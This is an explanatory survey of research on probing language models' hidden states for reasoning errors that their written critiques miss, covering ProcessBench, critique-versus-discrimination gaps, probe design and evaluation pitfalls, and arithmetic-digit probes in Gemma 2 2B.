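# Internal signals of reasoning errors that language models do not state

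## Reasoning errors, written critiques and hidden states

Language models sometimes make a mistake partway through a written solution, and they often accept the mistake when asked to check the work. Experiments from 2025 and 2026 found that the numbers a model computes internally for a wrong step can differ systematically from those for a correct one, even when nothing the model writes reflects the difference. Nearly all of this evidence comes from open-weight models with 0.6 to 72 billion parameters, which anyone can download and inspect.

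Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProcessBench*, give a short wrong solution that will serve as an example. The problem asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from Alibaba, answered along these lines:

- Step 0: Cosine repeats every 360°.
- Step 1: 568 − 360 = 208, so cos 568° = cos 208°.
- Step 2: Cosine is symmetric about 180°, so cos θ = cos(180° − θ), and therefore cos 208° = cos(−28°).
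- Step 3: Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28°.

That would make n equal to 28, but the right answer is 152. Step 2 drops a minus sign, since cos(180° − θ) is −cos θ. The algebra in step 3 is correct, but it starts from the wrong result in step 2.

Suppose another model reviews this solution and writes that step 2 "correctly uses the symmetry of cosine". The numbers the model computed while reading step 2 may still distinguish it from a correct step, even though the critique does not. To test this, a researcher can collect such numbers for thousands of right and wrong steps and train a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the two apart. If the probe flags step 2, then something in the model's computation separates this step from correct ones, and the critique does not reflect it. It is less clear whether the model "knows" about the error, since the probe may have detected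 only a superficial feature, such as the length of the step.

### Hidden states and stated judgments

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model keeps a list of numbers for each token and revises it in each layer, using information from earlier tokens. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, has 28 layers and 3,584 numbers in each hidden state, so a reasoning step of 50 tokens produces about five million numbers. To generate text, the model converts the final token's hidden state at the last layer into a score for every token in its vocabulary, uses the scores to pick the next token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

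Everything a model writes has therefore passed through its hidden states, but much of what they contain never affects which token comes next. Information flows only forward through the text, so the hidden states at the end of step 2 can depend on the problem and on steps 0 to 2, but not on step 3. The model runs the same computation whether it is writing the text or reading text that someone else supplied. A reasoning trace is the text a model writes step by step before its final answer. In recent reasoning models, a trace can be thousands of tokens long and include restarts and expressions of doubt.

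A model can express a judgment about correctness in several ways, and experiments differ in which they collect. A critique explains what is wrong and where. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model also from Alibaba, wrote a good critique of the cosine solution: it tried θ = 30°, noticed that cos 30° and cos 150° have opposite signs, and named step 2 as the error. A verdict is a bare yes or no. A correction replaces the error with the right content, with or without comment. A confidence score is a number the model attaches to an answer, such as 90 out of 100. These can disagree, because a model can return the verdict "incorrect" but fail to name the fault, or continue from a faulty line using the right value without mentioning the error. A claim that a model "did not state" an error should therefore always specify which kind of statement the researchers looked for.

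It also matters who wrote the text. A model may have made the mistake itself, or it may be reading someone else's work that contains a natural error or one a researcher planted. If the model wrote the wrong step, it gave those tokens a reasonable probability at the time, so there is less reason to expect them to stand out later. In supplied text, a wrong step may just be an unlikely string of tokens, and a hidden state could reflect that low probability without the model doing anything like checking the algebra.

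### Finding the first wrong step

ProcessBench made finding a wrong step a standard test of written judgment. It has 3,400 cases, each a problem with a solution divided into steps. The model under test, called the critic, must return the index of the earliest wrong step, counting from zero, or −1 if every step is sound. For the cosine solution, the answer is 2. Zheng and colleagues ask only for the earliest error because it is unclear whether a later step that is valid in itself but built on a mistake, such as step 3, counts as right or wrong.

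The benchmark has 400 cases from GSM8K, which consists of grade-school word problems, and 1,000 from each of three harder collections, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions, so the errors occurred naturally. Three annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, up to two more joined until three gave the same answer. About 30% of solutions were dropped during annotation, mostly because too few annotators agreed, and these may well include the hardest cases. Checking the final answer is no substitute for checking the steps, since 51.8% of Omni-MATH solutions with a correct final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.5% in GSM8K.

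The score combines two accuracies. Let *a* be the share of flawed solutions for which the critic names exactly the right step, and *b* the share of sound solutions that it passes. The score is their harmonic mean,

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

A critic that approves every solution has b = 100% and a = 0, so its F1 is zero. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct was not far from this pattern on Omni-MATH. It passed 96.3% of the correct solutions and located the error in 19.0% of the flawed ones, for an F1 of 31.7.

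A critic can score low without having approved the errors, though. Zhang, Fu and Jin (2026), in *Is Mathematical Problem-Solving Expertise in Large Language Models Associated with Assessment Performance?*, report an F1 of 9.2 for GPT-5 on the GSM8K cases, far below what much weaker models get elsewhere. One of their examples may explain why. On a problem about tan 315°, GPT-4 described exactly the mistake that the annotators had marked, but this counted as a miss because GPT-4 called it step 3 and the annotators called it step 2. If the models counted steps from one throughout and the annotators counted from zero, the low score is little evidence of how well the models find errors.

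The published ProcessBench averages are a poor guide to what the best critics can do today. In 2024, GPT-4o had an average F1 of 61.9, and o1-mini, an early OpenAI reasoning model, had 87.9. Among later general models, Feng, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Is PRM Necessary?*, measured 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 83.7 for QwQ-32B, neither of which was specially trained to grade steps. *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presents a purpose-built verifier with 14 billion parameters that averages 75.8, but the only proprietary models in its ProcessBench comparison are GPT-4o and o1-mini, with their 2024 scores.

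Newer models have been tested on similar tasks. In *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models* (2026), Gemini 3.1 found the first unsupported step in 82.5% of 100 synthetic traces, compared with 16.0% for GPT-4o. Gemini also classified 94.1% of individual steps correctly, so it was less accurate at finding the first unsupported step than at grading steps one at a time.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, applied the task to olympiad mathematics, mostly proofs. They collected 200 solutions by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 and had mathematicians grade all 1,860 steps, which took over 500 hours. GPT-5 scored an F1 of 69.7 at finding the first error, and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 52.5. Llama-3.3-70B scored 2.5, down from 58.0 on ProcessBench. It passed 97.6% of the sound solutions but located the error in only 1.3% of the flawed ones. Weaker critics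 tended to mark every step correct. In one solution, Gemini 2.5 Pro asserted a general claim but proved it for only one input. Seed-OSS-36B, a ByteDance model, accepted the step without mentioning the gap in the proof.

The prompt and the amount of reasoning also affect how well a model finds errors. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a yes or no on each step and inferred the first error from those answers, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 52.5 to 62.8, while Seed-OSS-36B's fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The step-by-step F1 of gpt-oss-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model, rose from 61.5 at its lowest reasoning setting to 74.6 at its highest. Some of the gap between an internal signal and a stated judgment may therefore come from the prompt, or from giving the critic too little room to reason. A probe that outperforms a quick yes-or-no judgment may still do worse than the best critique the model could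 write.

The same experiment leaves open whether models are worse at judging their own work. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of wrong steps when judging its own solutions, but GPT-5 also did worst on Gemini's solutions, so those errors may have been subtler.

### Generating, discriminating and critiquing

Before these benchmarks existed, *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) compared what a model can detect with what it can explain. The OpenAI team was developing models to help people evaluate answers that are hard to check. Such help fails if a model can tell that an answer is flawed but cannot explain the flaw to the person relying on it. To see how often this happens, the team trained models at five levels of capability, each to answer questions, say whether an answer contains a flaw, and write critiques of answers. Because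 one model did all these tasks, whatever it had learned for answering was in principle available for critiquing.

Their main task was to summarise one aspect of a passage, with human labellers as judges. They also used four synthetic tasks in which a program could check everything: adding two six-digit numbers, satisfying a logical formula (3-SAT), putting words in alphabetical order, and answering reading-comprehension questions from the RACE dataset.

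An answer, a yes or no and a paragraph of criticism have no common unit, so Saunders and colleagues used each ability to choose between answers and then measured how good the chosen answers were:

- Generation (G): take one answer from the model.
- Discrimination (D): take two answers and keep the one that the model rates less likely to contain a flaw. The rating is Pr[Yes] / (Pr[Yes] + Pr[No]), computed from the probabilities the model gives to the two words.
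- Critique (C): take two answers, have the model criticise each, and let the judge decide whether each critique is valid and how serious it is. Keep the answer with the less serious valid criticism.

The relevant gap is the CD gap, D minus C. If it is positive, choosing answers by the model's yes-or-no rating gives better results than choosing them by its critiques. One of the paper's measures is the win rate against a single sampled answer. When answers are either right or wrong, this equals (1 + accuracy − accuracy of G) / 2. If, hypothetically, single answers are right 60% of the time, the discriminator's picks 72% and the critique-guided picks 66%, the win rates are 0.50, 0.56 and 0.53, and the CD gap is 0.03.

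The gap was positive for summaries and for 3-SAT. Larger models wrote better critiques of summaries, but the gap between their ratings and their critiques stayed about the same from the weakest model to the strongest. Saunders and colleagues took this as a sign that even large models have relevant knowledge they do not put into critiques. The gap was negative for addition and RACE and, according to their appendix, for alphabetical order.

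Negative gaps probably result from how critiques are scored, rather than from models being able to explain flaws they cannot detect. In the critique condition, a judge with access to the truth rejects invalid critiques. A model that has no idea which digit of a sum is wrong can name one at random without penalty, because the checking program rejects bad guesses, while a lucky guess shows that the answer is wrong. The discriminator has no judge to filter out its mistakes. Saunders and colleagues suspected that this explained the negative gaps, and expected critiques to fall behind again if the model had to rate their validity itself, but they did not investigate this on these tasks. They also pointed out that writing a critique may help a model work out whether an answer is wrong, which would also favour C.

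The positive gaps also have another possible explanation. Saunders and colleagues note that, for summaries, the discriminator might detect a particular labeller's writing style and predict that this labeller's answers tend to be criticised. It would then rate an answer as flawed without having found a flaw that a critique could describe. A similar objection applies to probes, because a classifier can predict errors from features that have nothing to do with the error.

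A model can also correctly judge solutions to problems it fails to solve. Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B attempt the ProcessBench problems as well as judge the solutions. It judged 83% of solutions correctly on the problems it solved and 72% on the 738 it failed to solve. A model's failure to solve a problem is therefore weak evidence that it cannot recognise a wrong answer.

The discriminator of Saunders and colleagues relied on the model's output probabilities for "Yes" and "No". Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (2022), showed models their own proposed answers and used the probability of the reply "True" as a score, which tracked correctness fairly well in large models. They also trained an additional output to predict, from the question alone, whether the model would answer correctly. Its predictions were good for the kinds of question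 it had trained on but less reliable for new ones. Azaria and Mitchell, in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (2023), used hidden states instead of the model's output. They trained a small neural network on the hidden states that two models of about 7 billion parameters computed for short factual statements, on subjects such as cities, animals and chemical elements. On subjects left out of the training, it distinguished true statements from false ones with an average accuracy of 71% to 83%, depending on the model. Kadavath and colleagues scored whole answers, and Azaria and Mitchell scored single sentences. Neither group looked for a wrong step inside a longer solution, where a line can be true but not follow from the previous one.

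## How an error probe is built and tested

A reasoning trace can be wrong in several senses and has thousands of tokens where the hidden state could be read, whereas a single sentence needs only one label and has one natural place to read it. Two probes with the same score on reasoning traces may therefore have learned quite different things.

Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, use nearly the simplest method possible. A model writes a solution to each of 100 competition problems, and the researchers label each solution right or wrong by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. They save the hidden state of each solution's last token at every candidate layer and train one classifier per layer to separate wrong solutions from right ones. They keep the layer that does best in cross-validation and test its classifier on 200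 other problems. Other groups change nearly every part of this method.

### Cutting traces into steps

A probe for individual steps needs a rule for where each step ends. *ReProbe* (Ni, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) prompted ordinary models to put each step on its own line. Reasoning models do not follow such instructions while they think, so for them it counted each sentence as a step. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) split traces at blank lines and merged neighbouring pieces until each had at least 400 tokens. *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) started a new piece at words such as "wait" or "alternatively", then merged pieces until each contained an answer to the problem.

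The cosine solution from the previous section has four steps under the one-line rule and probably only one under the 400-token rule. A probe that picks out the right 400-token step narrows the error to roughly 300 words, which may contain a dozen calculations.

### Five meanings of "wrong"

Researchers have used five labels. They can disagree about the same piece of text, as the cosine solution shows.

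| Label | Usual source | In the cosine solution |
|---|---|---|
| Validity of a single step | People or a judge model | Step 2 is wrong. Step 3 is valid algebra on a wrong premise, so its label depends on the rules. |
| Correctness of an intermediate answer | A judge model with the reference answer | Only the step that arrives at 28 gets a label, and it is wrong. |
| Correctness of the final answer | A comparison with the reference answer | The whole trace is wrong, including the sound steps 0 and 1. |
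| Presence of a planted error | The researcher who planted it | No label, because the error is natural. |
| Chance of still reaching a correct answer | Repeated continuations by the model | Perhaps 0.75 after step 1 and 0.25 after step 2. |

Step validity is the label closest to what a critic has to judge, but it is expensive to collect. Ni and colleagues had DeepSeek-R1 label the steps while it could see the reference answer. Its labels matched human labels on 95% of steps in PRM800K, a collection of annotated solutions, and on about 90% elsewhere. Even a small rate of mislabelling matters because errors are rare. If 6% of steps are wrong, a judge that mislabels 5% of all steps makes almost as many mistakes as there are real errors.

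Labels for intermediate answers suit long traces, in which a model may give an answer, express doubt about it and give another. Zhang and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash extract each intermediate answer and mark it right or wrong. The final answer is even easier to check, but ProcessBench showed that it can be an unreliable indicator of whether the steps are correct.

Planting an error gives researchers an exact label without a judge. In *The Knowing-Saying Gap*, Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk (2026) took multi-step arithmetic problems and replaced one intermediate result with a wrong number, such as one that was off by one or ten times too large. They paired each corrupted version with a correct version of the same question, so a probe could not succeed by recognising hard problems. The two versions still differ in their digits, though, and a model may still reach the right answer despite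 the planted error. Goel and colleagues found that a probe could detect the corruption almost perfectly but could barely predict whether the model would go on to answer wrongly.

To estimate the chance of still reaching a correct answer, researchers stop a trace after some step and let the model finish it several times. These continuations are called rollouts. With K rollouts from step t, the estimate is

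p̂ₜ = (number of rollouts that end in the correct answer) / K.

If two of eight continuations after step 2 end with n = 152, the estimated chance of success is 0.25. Subhnil and colleagues mostly used 8 rollouts and sometimes 16, so their estimates are noisy. When the true chance is about 0.1, an estimate from 8 rollouts has a standard deviation of about 0.1. The label also depends on the model as much as on the text. The chance of success can stay high after an invalid step if the model tends to correct the mistake later, and it can fall sharply after a valid step that leads to a dead end. A rollout that reaches the right answer by a bad argument still counts as a success.

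### Choosing the token

Most groups read the hidden state at the last token of the step or trace, since it can draw on everything before it. *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models* (Sun, Stolfo and Sachan, 2025) uses the equals sign in sums such as "327+471=". The model has not yet started to write the result at that point, so the probe's signal cannot come from the digits of the written answer. *Decoding the Critique Mechanism in Large Reasoning Models* (Phan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) instead averages the hidden states over all tokens of the final answer.

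Goel and colleagues tried probing both the last token and an average over the whole prompt. At layer 0, before any computation, the last token's hidden state depends only on which token it is, and the clean and corrupted versions end in the same token. A probe on the last token should therefore score at chance there, which provides a useful check, and it did. A probe on the average could score above chance even at layer 0, because the average includes the wrong digits.

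It is also easy to read the wrong token. Subhnil and colleagues report as a limitation that, in about half of their traces, the state saved for the final step belonged to an earlier step.

### Training the classifier

The standard probe is a logistic regression. It multiplies each number in the hidden state **h** by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant b, and squeezes the sum into a probability between 0 and 1:

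p(error | **h**) = σ(**w** · **h** + b), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Researchers first standardise **h**, so that each of its numbers has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 over the training data. Training then looks for the weights **w** and the constant b that minimise the loss. In the version of Yuan and colleagues, with N traces and yᵢ = 1 for a wrong one, the loss is

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ [yᵢ log pᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − pᵢ)] + (1/2C) ‖**w**‖².

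The sum penalizes confident mistakes. A wrong trace adds about 0.11 to the sum if p = 0.9 and about 2.3 if p = 0.1. The last term penalizes large weights, and a smaller C makes this penalty stronger. Yuan and colleagues set C = 0.1.

The penalty matters because the probe has so many weights. A hidden state in Qwen2.5-3B has 2,048 numbers, and Yuan and colleagues trained on 100 traces. With more numbers than traces, some set of weights will separate the two classes perfectly under almost any labelling, including a random one, so a perfect score on the training data is no evidence that the probe can detect errors.

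If only one step in twenty is wrong, a probe can reach 95% accuracy by labeling every step as correct. To counter this, Ni et al. and Zhang et al. weight examples of the rarer class more heavily in the loss.

A linear probe can only find information that lies along a single direction in the hidden states. Some groups use a small neural network with one hidden layer to allow for other arrangements, but this has often made little difference. Zhang and colleagues searched over network sizes, and many of their best probes had no hidden layer, which makes them linear. Yuan and colleagues got slightly worse results from a small network than from logistic regression. Arithmetic is a partial exception. Sun and colleagues saw signs that Gemma 2 2B arranges digits in a circle. A probe that had to output the digit as a weighted sum failed, while one that measured an angle worked.

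A transformer probe makes sense when the evidence is spread over many tokens or steps and training data is plentiful. The one in *ReProbe* has fewer than 10 million parameters. It reads every token of a step and averages the results into one score. Subhnil and colleagues take one hidden state per step, and their probe for correctness combines the states of steps 1 to t into a score for step t. The probe has 15 to 17 million parameters, and they trained it on roughly 100,000 traces.

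Every step of a trace was given the label of its final answer, so sound early steps were marked wrong if the final answer was wrong. A probe trained on these labels still in effect estimates the chance of reaching a correct answer from each step, as far as the hidden states contain that information. This is because many traces begin similarly and end differently, and the loss is lowest when the probe outputs the share of them that end in a correct answer.

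### AUROC and calibration error

Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong case gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose three wrong steps score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and three correct steps score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. That makes nine pairs of a wrong and a correct step:

- 0.9 is higher than all three correct scores: 3 pairs in the right order.
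- 0.7 is also higher than all three: 3 pairs.
- 0.4 is higher than 0.3 and 0.2 but lower than 0.6: 2 pairs.

Eight of the nine pairs are in the right order, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. A tie counts as half a pair. Guessing gives 0.5 on average and perfect separation gives 1.

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so nobody has to choose a cutoff first, but a probe with a high AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 steps are wrong, a cutoff that flags 80% of the wrong steps and 10% of the correct ones catches 40 errors and raises 95 false alarms. Ni and colleagues therefore report the area under the precision-recall curve, which falls when most flags are false. Random guessing scores about the same as the share of wrong steps, which was 0.06 on their GSM8K traces and 0.59 on one of their planning tasks, so results on this measure are hard to compare between datasets.

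A probe is well calibrated if its scores can be read as probabilities. Suppose a probe gives ten steps an error probability of 0.9, and six of them are wrong. It gives another ten steps 0.2, and two of those are wrong. The first group's error rate is 0.6, which is 0.3 below the prediction, and the second group's is 0.2, as predicted. The expected calibration error is the average of these gaps, weighted by group size, which here gives (10/20) × 0.3 + (10/20) × 0 = 0.15. With real data, researchers sort the scores into bins, often ten of equal width, and compare the average score in each bin with the share of steps that are wrong.

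A probe can do well on calibration error and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If 30% of all steps are wrong and a probe gives every step a score of 0.3, its calibration error is zero but its AUROC is 0.5. A probe that ranks steps well but gives probabilities too close to 0 or 1 is easier to fix. A common method, temperature scaling, divides the sum **w** · **h** + b by a constant fitted on held-out data. This moves the probabilities towards or away from 0.5 without changing their order, so the AUROC stays the same.

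### Choosing a layer and testing on new problems

Researchers use five-fold cross-validation to choose which layer to probe. They divide the training data into five parts, train the probe on four, test it on the fifth, and repeat until each part has been the test set once. They do this at every layer and keep the layer with the highest average AUROC. The best layer varies by model. Yuan and colleagues selected layer 8 in Phi-3.5-mini and layer 64 in Qwen2.5-72B.

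The best layer's score tends to be too high, because the highest of several dozen noisy scores is probably due in part to luck. Yuan and colleagues' probe for Qwen2.5-1.5B had an AUROC of 0.92 in cross-validation and 0.72 on new problems. Some of that drop may be noise, since they had 100 training problems, and the probes for three of their other models did better on the new problems than in cross-validation. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) avoid the bias by choosing the layer separately in each fold, without using the data held out for testing. This changed their score by only about 0.001, because they ended up with the same layer in every fold.

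The test problems should also be absent from the training set. Subhnil and colleagues had about four traces for each of 35,854 problems. When they divided the traces at random, 97.6% of the test traces shared a problem with at least one training trace. A probe could then score well by recognising problems that the model usually fails, without detecting errors in the reasoning. Keeping all traces of a problem on the same side of the split prevents this. In this study, the AUROC was nearly the same with either split, but in one comparison between two kinds of failure, the difference shrank by more than half under the stricter split.

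Some groups hold out whole categories of examples as well as individual problems. Villuri and colleagues, who tested logical deductions, held out every example with a given logical structure. Goel and colleagues trained on four kinds of planted error and tested on the fifth, to see whether the probe had learned something more general than the signs of particular errors, such as a number ten times too large.

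### Problem difficulty

New problems still differ in difficulty, and a probe can score well by detecting difficulty alone. Suppose a model gets a hard problem wrong in 8 of 10 attempts and an easy one wrong in 2 of 10. A probe that gives every attempt at the hard problem the same high error score and every attempt at the easy one the same low score does not distinguish right from wrong attempts at either problem. Yet of the 100 pairs of a wrong and a right attempt, it orders 64 correctly, ties on 32 and gets 4 backwards. Counting each tie as half, its AUROC is (64 + 16)/100 = 0.80.

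Bulut (2026), in *It's the Problem, Not the Path*, writes the overall AUROC as a mixture:

AUROC = λ · AUROC(within problems) + (1 − λ) · AUROC(between problems),

where λ is the share of pairs in which both attempts are at the same problem. In the example λ is 0.32. Any score that depends on the problem alone ties on all of these pairs and so has a within-problem AUROC of exactly 0.5. If there is only one attempt per problem, λ is zero, and the overall AUROC cannot show that the probe has learned anything about the attempt itself. This is a real danger. On 192,000 solutions by DeepSeek-R1, a measure of difficulty that ignored the reasoning reached 0.873. Bulut also rebuilt a published kind of probe that predicts success from the first few tokens. It scored 0.849 overall and 0.496 within problems.

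The remedy is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. Yuan and colleagues sampled five solutions to each of 50 problems and found higher average error scores for the wrong ones, but only 13 to 24 of the problems, depending on the model, had both right and wrong solutions. This comparison can also mislead. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested a probe on pairs of answers to the same question, and the probe favoured the correct answer in 74% of pairs. In most pairs, the incorrect answer committed to a final answer sooner. In the rest, the probe was right only 52% of the time, close to chance, so it may have been detecting timing rather than errors.

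### Visible text and the answer margin

A text baseline predicts correctness from the words alone. If it does as well as the probe, the hidden states have added nothing to what the text already shows. When Villuri and colleagues had models write out conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and whether it was complete, predicted correctness at least as well as the probes did. The models mostly failed by writing fragments, which are easy to spot in the text. Careless labeling makes this problem worse. If a program marks an answer correct because it contains certain keywords, the label partly depends on wording, and any probe that picks up wording will seem to detect correctness.

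A probe's measured advantage depends heavily on the baseline it is compared with. Subhnil and colleagues decided in advance that a probe had to beat the best text baseline by 0.05 AUROC to count as using hidden information. Their probe scored 0.81 with both models, but it failed the test because the best baseline, a set of decision trees over eleven text features, scored 0.78 and 0.77. The probe would have passed against a logistic regression on the same features, which scored 0.75 and 0.74. Yuan and colleagues report a much larger gap, 0.79 against 0.59 on the first step of a solution, but their baseline uses only how often words occur, so it is unlikely to detect a dropped minus sign.

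A hidden state is computed from the text before it, so a good enough reader could in principle work out its contents from that text. When researchers write that an error signal is "absent from the text", they can only mean that their text baseline did not find it.

Researchers can also remove a suspect feature from the data statistically, but this fails if the feature and the label always go together. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) used a probe to distinguish three kinds of reasoning with 100% accuracy. Accuracy fell to chance once they removed the question's source, the number of answer options and the response length. But each kind of reasoning came from its own benchmark, so removing the source also removed the label. Researchers cannot use such a dataset to determine whether the probe detects reasoning or format.

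When the model's stated judgment is a yes or no, the obvious comparison for a probe is the answer margin, which is the score the model gives to YES minus its score for NO just before it answers. Suppose a model checks four conclusions, and the margins are 5 and 4 for the two valid ones and 3 and 2 for the two invalid ones. All four margins are above zero, so the model answers YES every time. It appears unable to tell the conclusions apart, but both valid ones have higher margins than the invalid ones, so a cutoff of 3.5 instead of 0 would give four correct verdicts.

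In this example, the model's knowledge reaches its output scores and is lost only when the model turns the margin into a word. A researcher who compared a probe only with the YES answers would miss this and conclude that the knowledge never reaches the output. Villuri and colleagues found that this loss explained most of the gap between probes and stated answers in the small models they tested. Researchers can compute the margin from the model's output scores, without access to its hidden states, but it exists only for questions with fixed answers, and a written critique has no equally simple equivalent.

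### Control labels

A flexible probe might learn to do the task itself instead of detecting information the model has already computed. Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. As a control, they gave every word in the vocabulary a fixed random tag, so "cat" might always be tagged as a preposition, and trained probes to predict those tags. The language model could not have learned the random tags, so the probe had to memorise them. Hewitt and Liang define selectivity as the probe's accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control.

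A linear probe got 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, for a selectivity (the difference between the two scores) of 26.0. A neural network with one hidden layer got 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of 4.5. The two probes were about equally accurate on the real task, but the network could also learn most of the random one. When Hewitt and Liang shrank its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10, selectivity rose to 16.6 and accuracy on the real task hardly changed.

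The random tags in a control task still depend on the word's identity, which hidden states contain. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) therefore disputes the assumption that success on a control task comes from the probe alone. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) points out that low selectivity means only that we cannot tell what the probe relied on.

Control tasks were designed for single words, and Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers* that it is less clear how to apply them to whole sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) adapts them to reasoning traces to check whether probes rely on a state's position in the trace. Its probes predict whether transplanting a hidden state from a trace into another run will succeed, which happens more often with states from early in the trace. One control gives all states at the same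 position the same random label, so a probe can solve it only by working out the position. Another shuffles the true labels among states at the same position. Probes trained on the true labels beat this shuffled control by 0.26 to 0.28 AUROC on average, so they had learned more than a state's position.

Shuffling the labels also tests whether a score could be due to chance. Villuri and colleagues shuffled the right and wrong labels within each logical structure many times and compared the resulting scores with the score from the real labels. If shuffled labels often score as high as the real ones, the real result could easily be luck.

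### Decodable and used

A probe can pass all of these tests and still find information that the model doesn't use. Researchers train the probe after the model is finished, and its training doesn't depend on whether later layers use the direction it finds. For example, hidden states probably contain a rough record of a step's length, and a probe could extract it even if length didn't affect the model's verdict. Belinkov calls this disconnect between what a probe finds and what the model uses a main limitation of probing.

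Being able to decode information easily from a model's hidden states doesn't show whether the model uses it, so researchers have to change the information and see how the model's behaviour changes. Belinkov reviews an experiment in which Elazar and colleagues trained linear probes for properties such as part of speech, removed the directions they found from the hidden states, and repeated this until the probes could find little more. Some properties that had been easy to decode mattered little for predicting words. However, when Giulianelli and colleagues nudged hidden states towards the correct grammatical number, their model became better at matching verbs to subjects on examples designed to test this.

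The usual method for reasoning errors is steering, which adds a vector to the model's hidden states, or subtracts one, while the model runs. Yuan and colleagues subtracted the direction their probe found and saw at most small gains in accuracy. Phan and colleagues added a vector computed from traces with planted errors, and their models became better at spotting mistakes. Both kinds of result are hard to interpret. Steering may have no effect because the probe found a direction that only correlates with the one the model uses. Even when steering works, the added vector may have pushed the model into a state it would never reach on its own.

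A failed probe does not prove that information is absent either, because a model can use information that the standard tools miss. Subhnil and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Nadaf in which adding certain vectors changed models' answers, although none of three decoding methods could read the answer from the hidden states. This happened in only 5 of 72 combinations of task and model.

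## Arithmetic errors that models make or approve while encoding the right result

Addition avoids many labeling problems because every sum has one right answer, which a program can check. Two experiments on small models used simple sums to compare what a model writes with what its hidden states contain. One examined sums that the model got wrong, and the other examined wrong sums that it accepted in someone else's solution.

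### Reading a digit before the model writes it

Sun and colleagues had Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with 26 layers, add pairs of three-digit numbers with totals below 1,000. It got only 3,329 of 319,972 sums wrong (1.04%), and all but one of the wrong totals had the wrong hundreds digit. Gemma writes numbers one digit at a time, starting with the hundreds digit right after the equals sign. The hidden state at the equals sign is therefore the last one before the model writes the digit where nearly all the mistakes occur.

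If a model answers 652 + 185 with 937 instead of 837, a probe at the equals sign could target either the 9 the model is about to write or the 8 it should write. Sun and colleagues trained separate probes for the two at every layer. They used 800 sums, about half of which the model had got wrong, and kept 30% for testing.

When they plotted the hidden states along the two directions in which these varied most, the states at layer 25 formed groups by digit, arranged roughly in a circle. Layer 15 showed no such groups. The circular probe relies on this layout. It learns two lists of weights, **w**₁ and **w**₂, and multiplies each with the hidden state **h** to get the two coordinates of a point in a plane. The digit then follows from the point's angle:

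θ = atan2(**w**₁ · **h**, **w**₂ · **h**), with θ between 0 and 2π

digit = 10θ / 2π

The function atan2 turns two coordinates into an angle. Each digit takes up 36° of the circle, so an angle of 216° gives 6, and an angle of 290° gives 8.06, which rounds to 8.

A linear regression probe outputs the digit as a weighted sum, **w** · **h** + b, rounded to the nearest whole number. It did badly at every layer. A weighted sum measures how far a point lies along a straight line, and two digits on opposite sides of a circle can be equally far along that line. The totals run from 200 to 999, so the hundreds digit is between 2 and 9. If these eight digits sat exactly 36° apart on a perfect circle, the best-fitting weighted sum would give 3.25 for both 2 and 4, and 7.75 for both 7 and 9. It would still get half of the digits right after rounding, so the circle may not fully explain the poor results.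 Overfitting may have contributed, since the probe had 2,304 weights and only 560 training sums.

Logistic regression, which also uses weighted sums, worked well. It computes a separate score for each digit and picks the highest, so the digits don't have to lie in order along a line. A simple probe can therefore read the digit, and the failure of linear regression shows only that the model doesn't store the digit as a position on a simple number line.

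Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, had already used circular probes on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They recovered every digit of a number about 91% of the time with one circle per digit, but less than 1% of the time with a single circle for the whole number. They also tested whether Llama uses these circles. Moving a digit to the opposite side of its circle should change it by 5, so moving the tens digit of 375 should give 325. When they did this while the model was adding zero to a number, it wrote exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases and came close in about half. The circles therefore affect what the model writes, but it probably stores the number in other ways too.

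The circle may not close in every model. *The Shape of Addition* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) found that 0 and 9 lie far apart in the last layer of Qwen3-4B. We can't tell from Sun and colleagues' sums whether they are also far apart in Gemma, because the hundreds digits in those sums are never 0 or 1.

### The right digit behind a wrong answer

In Gemma's last few layers, the circular, logistic and neural-network probes predicted the digit that the model was about to write with about 92% accuracy, and the correct digit with over 90% accuracy. Since the model got about half of these sums wrong, the probes for the correct digit must have been right on roughly 80% or more of the wrong ones, whereas a probe that only detected the model's upcoming answer would have been right on none of them.

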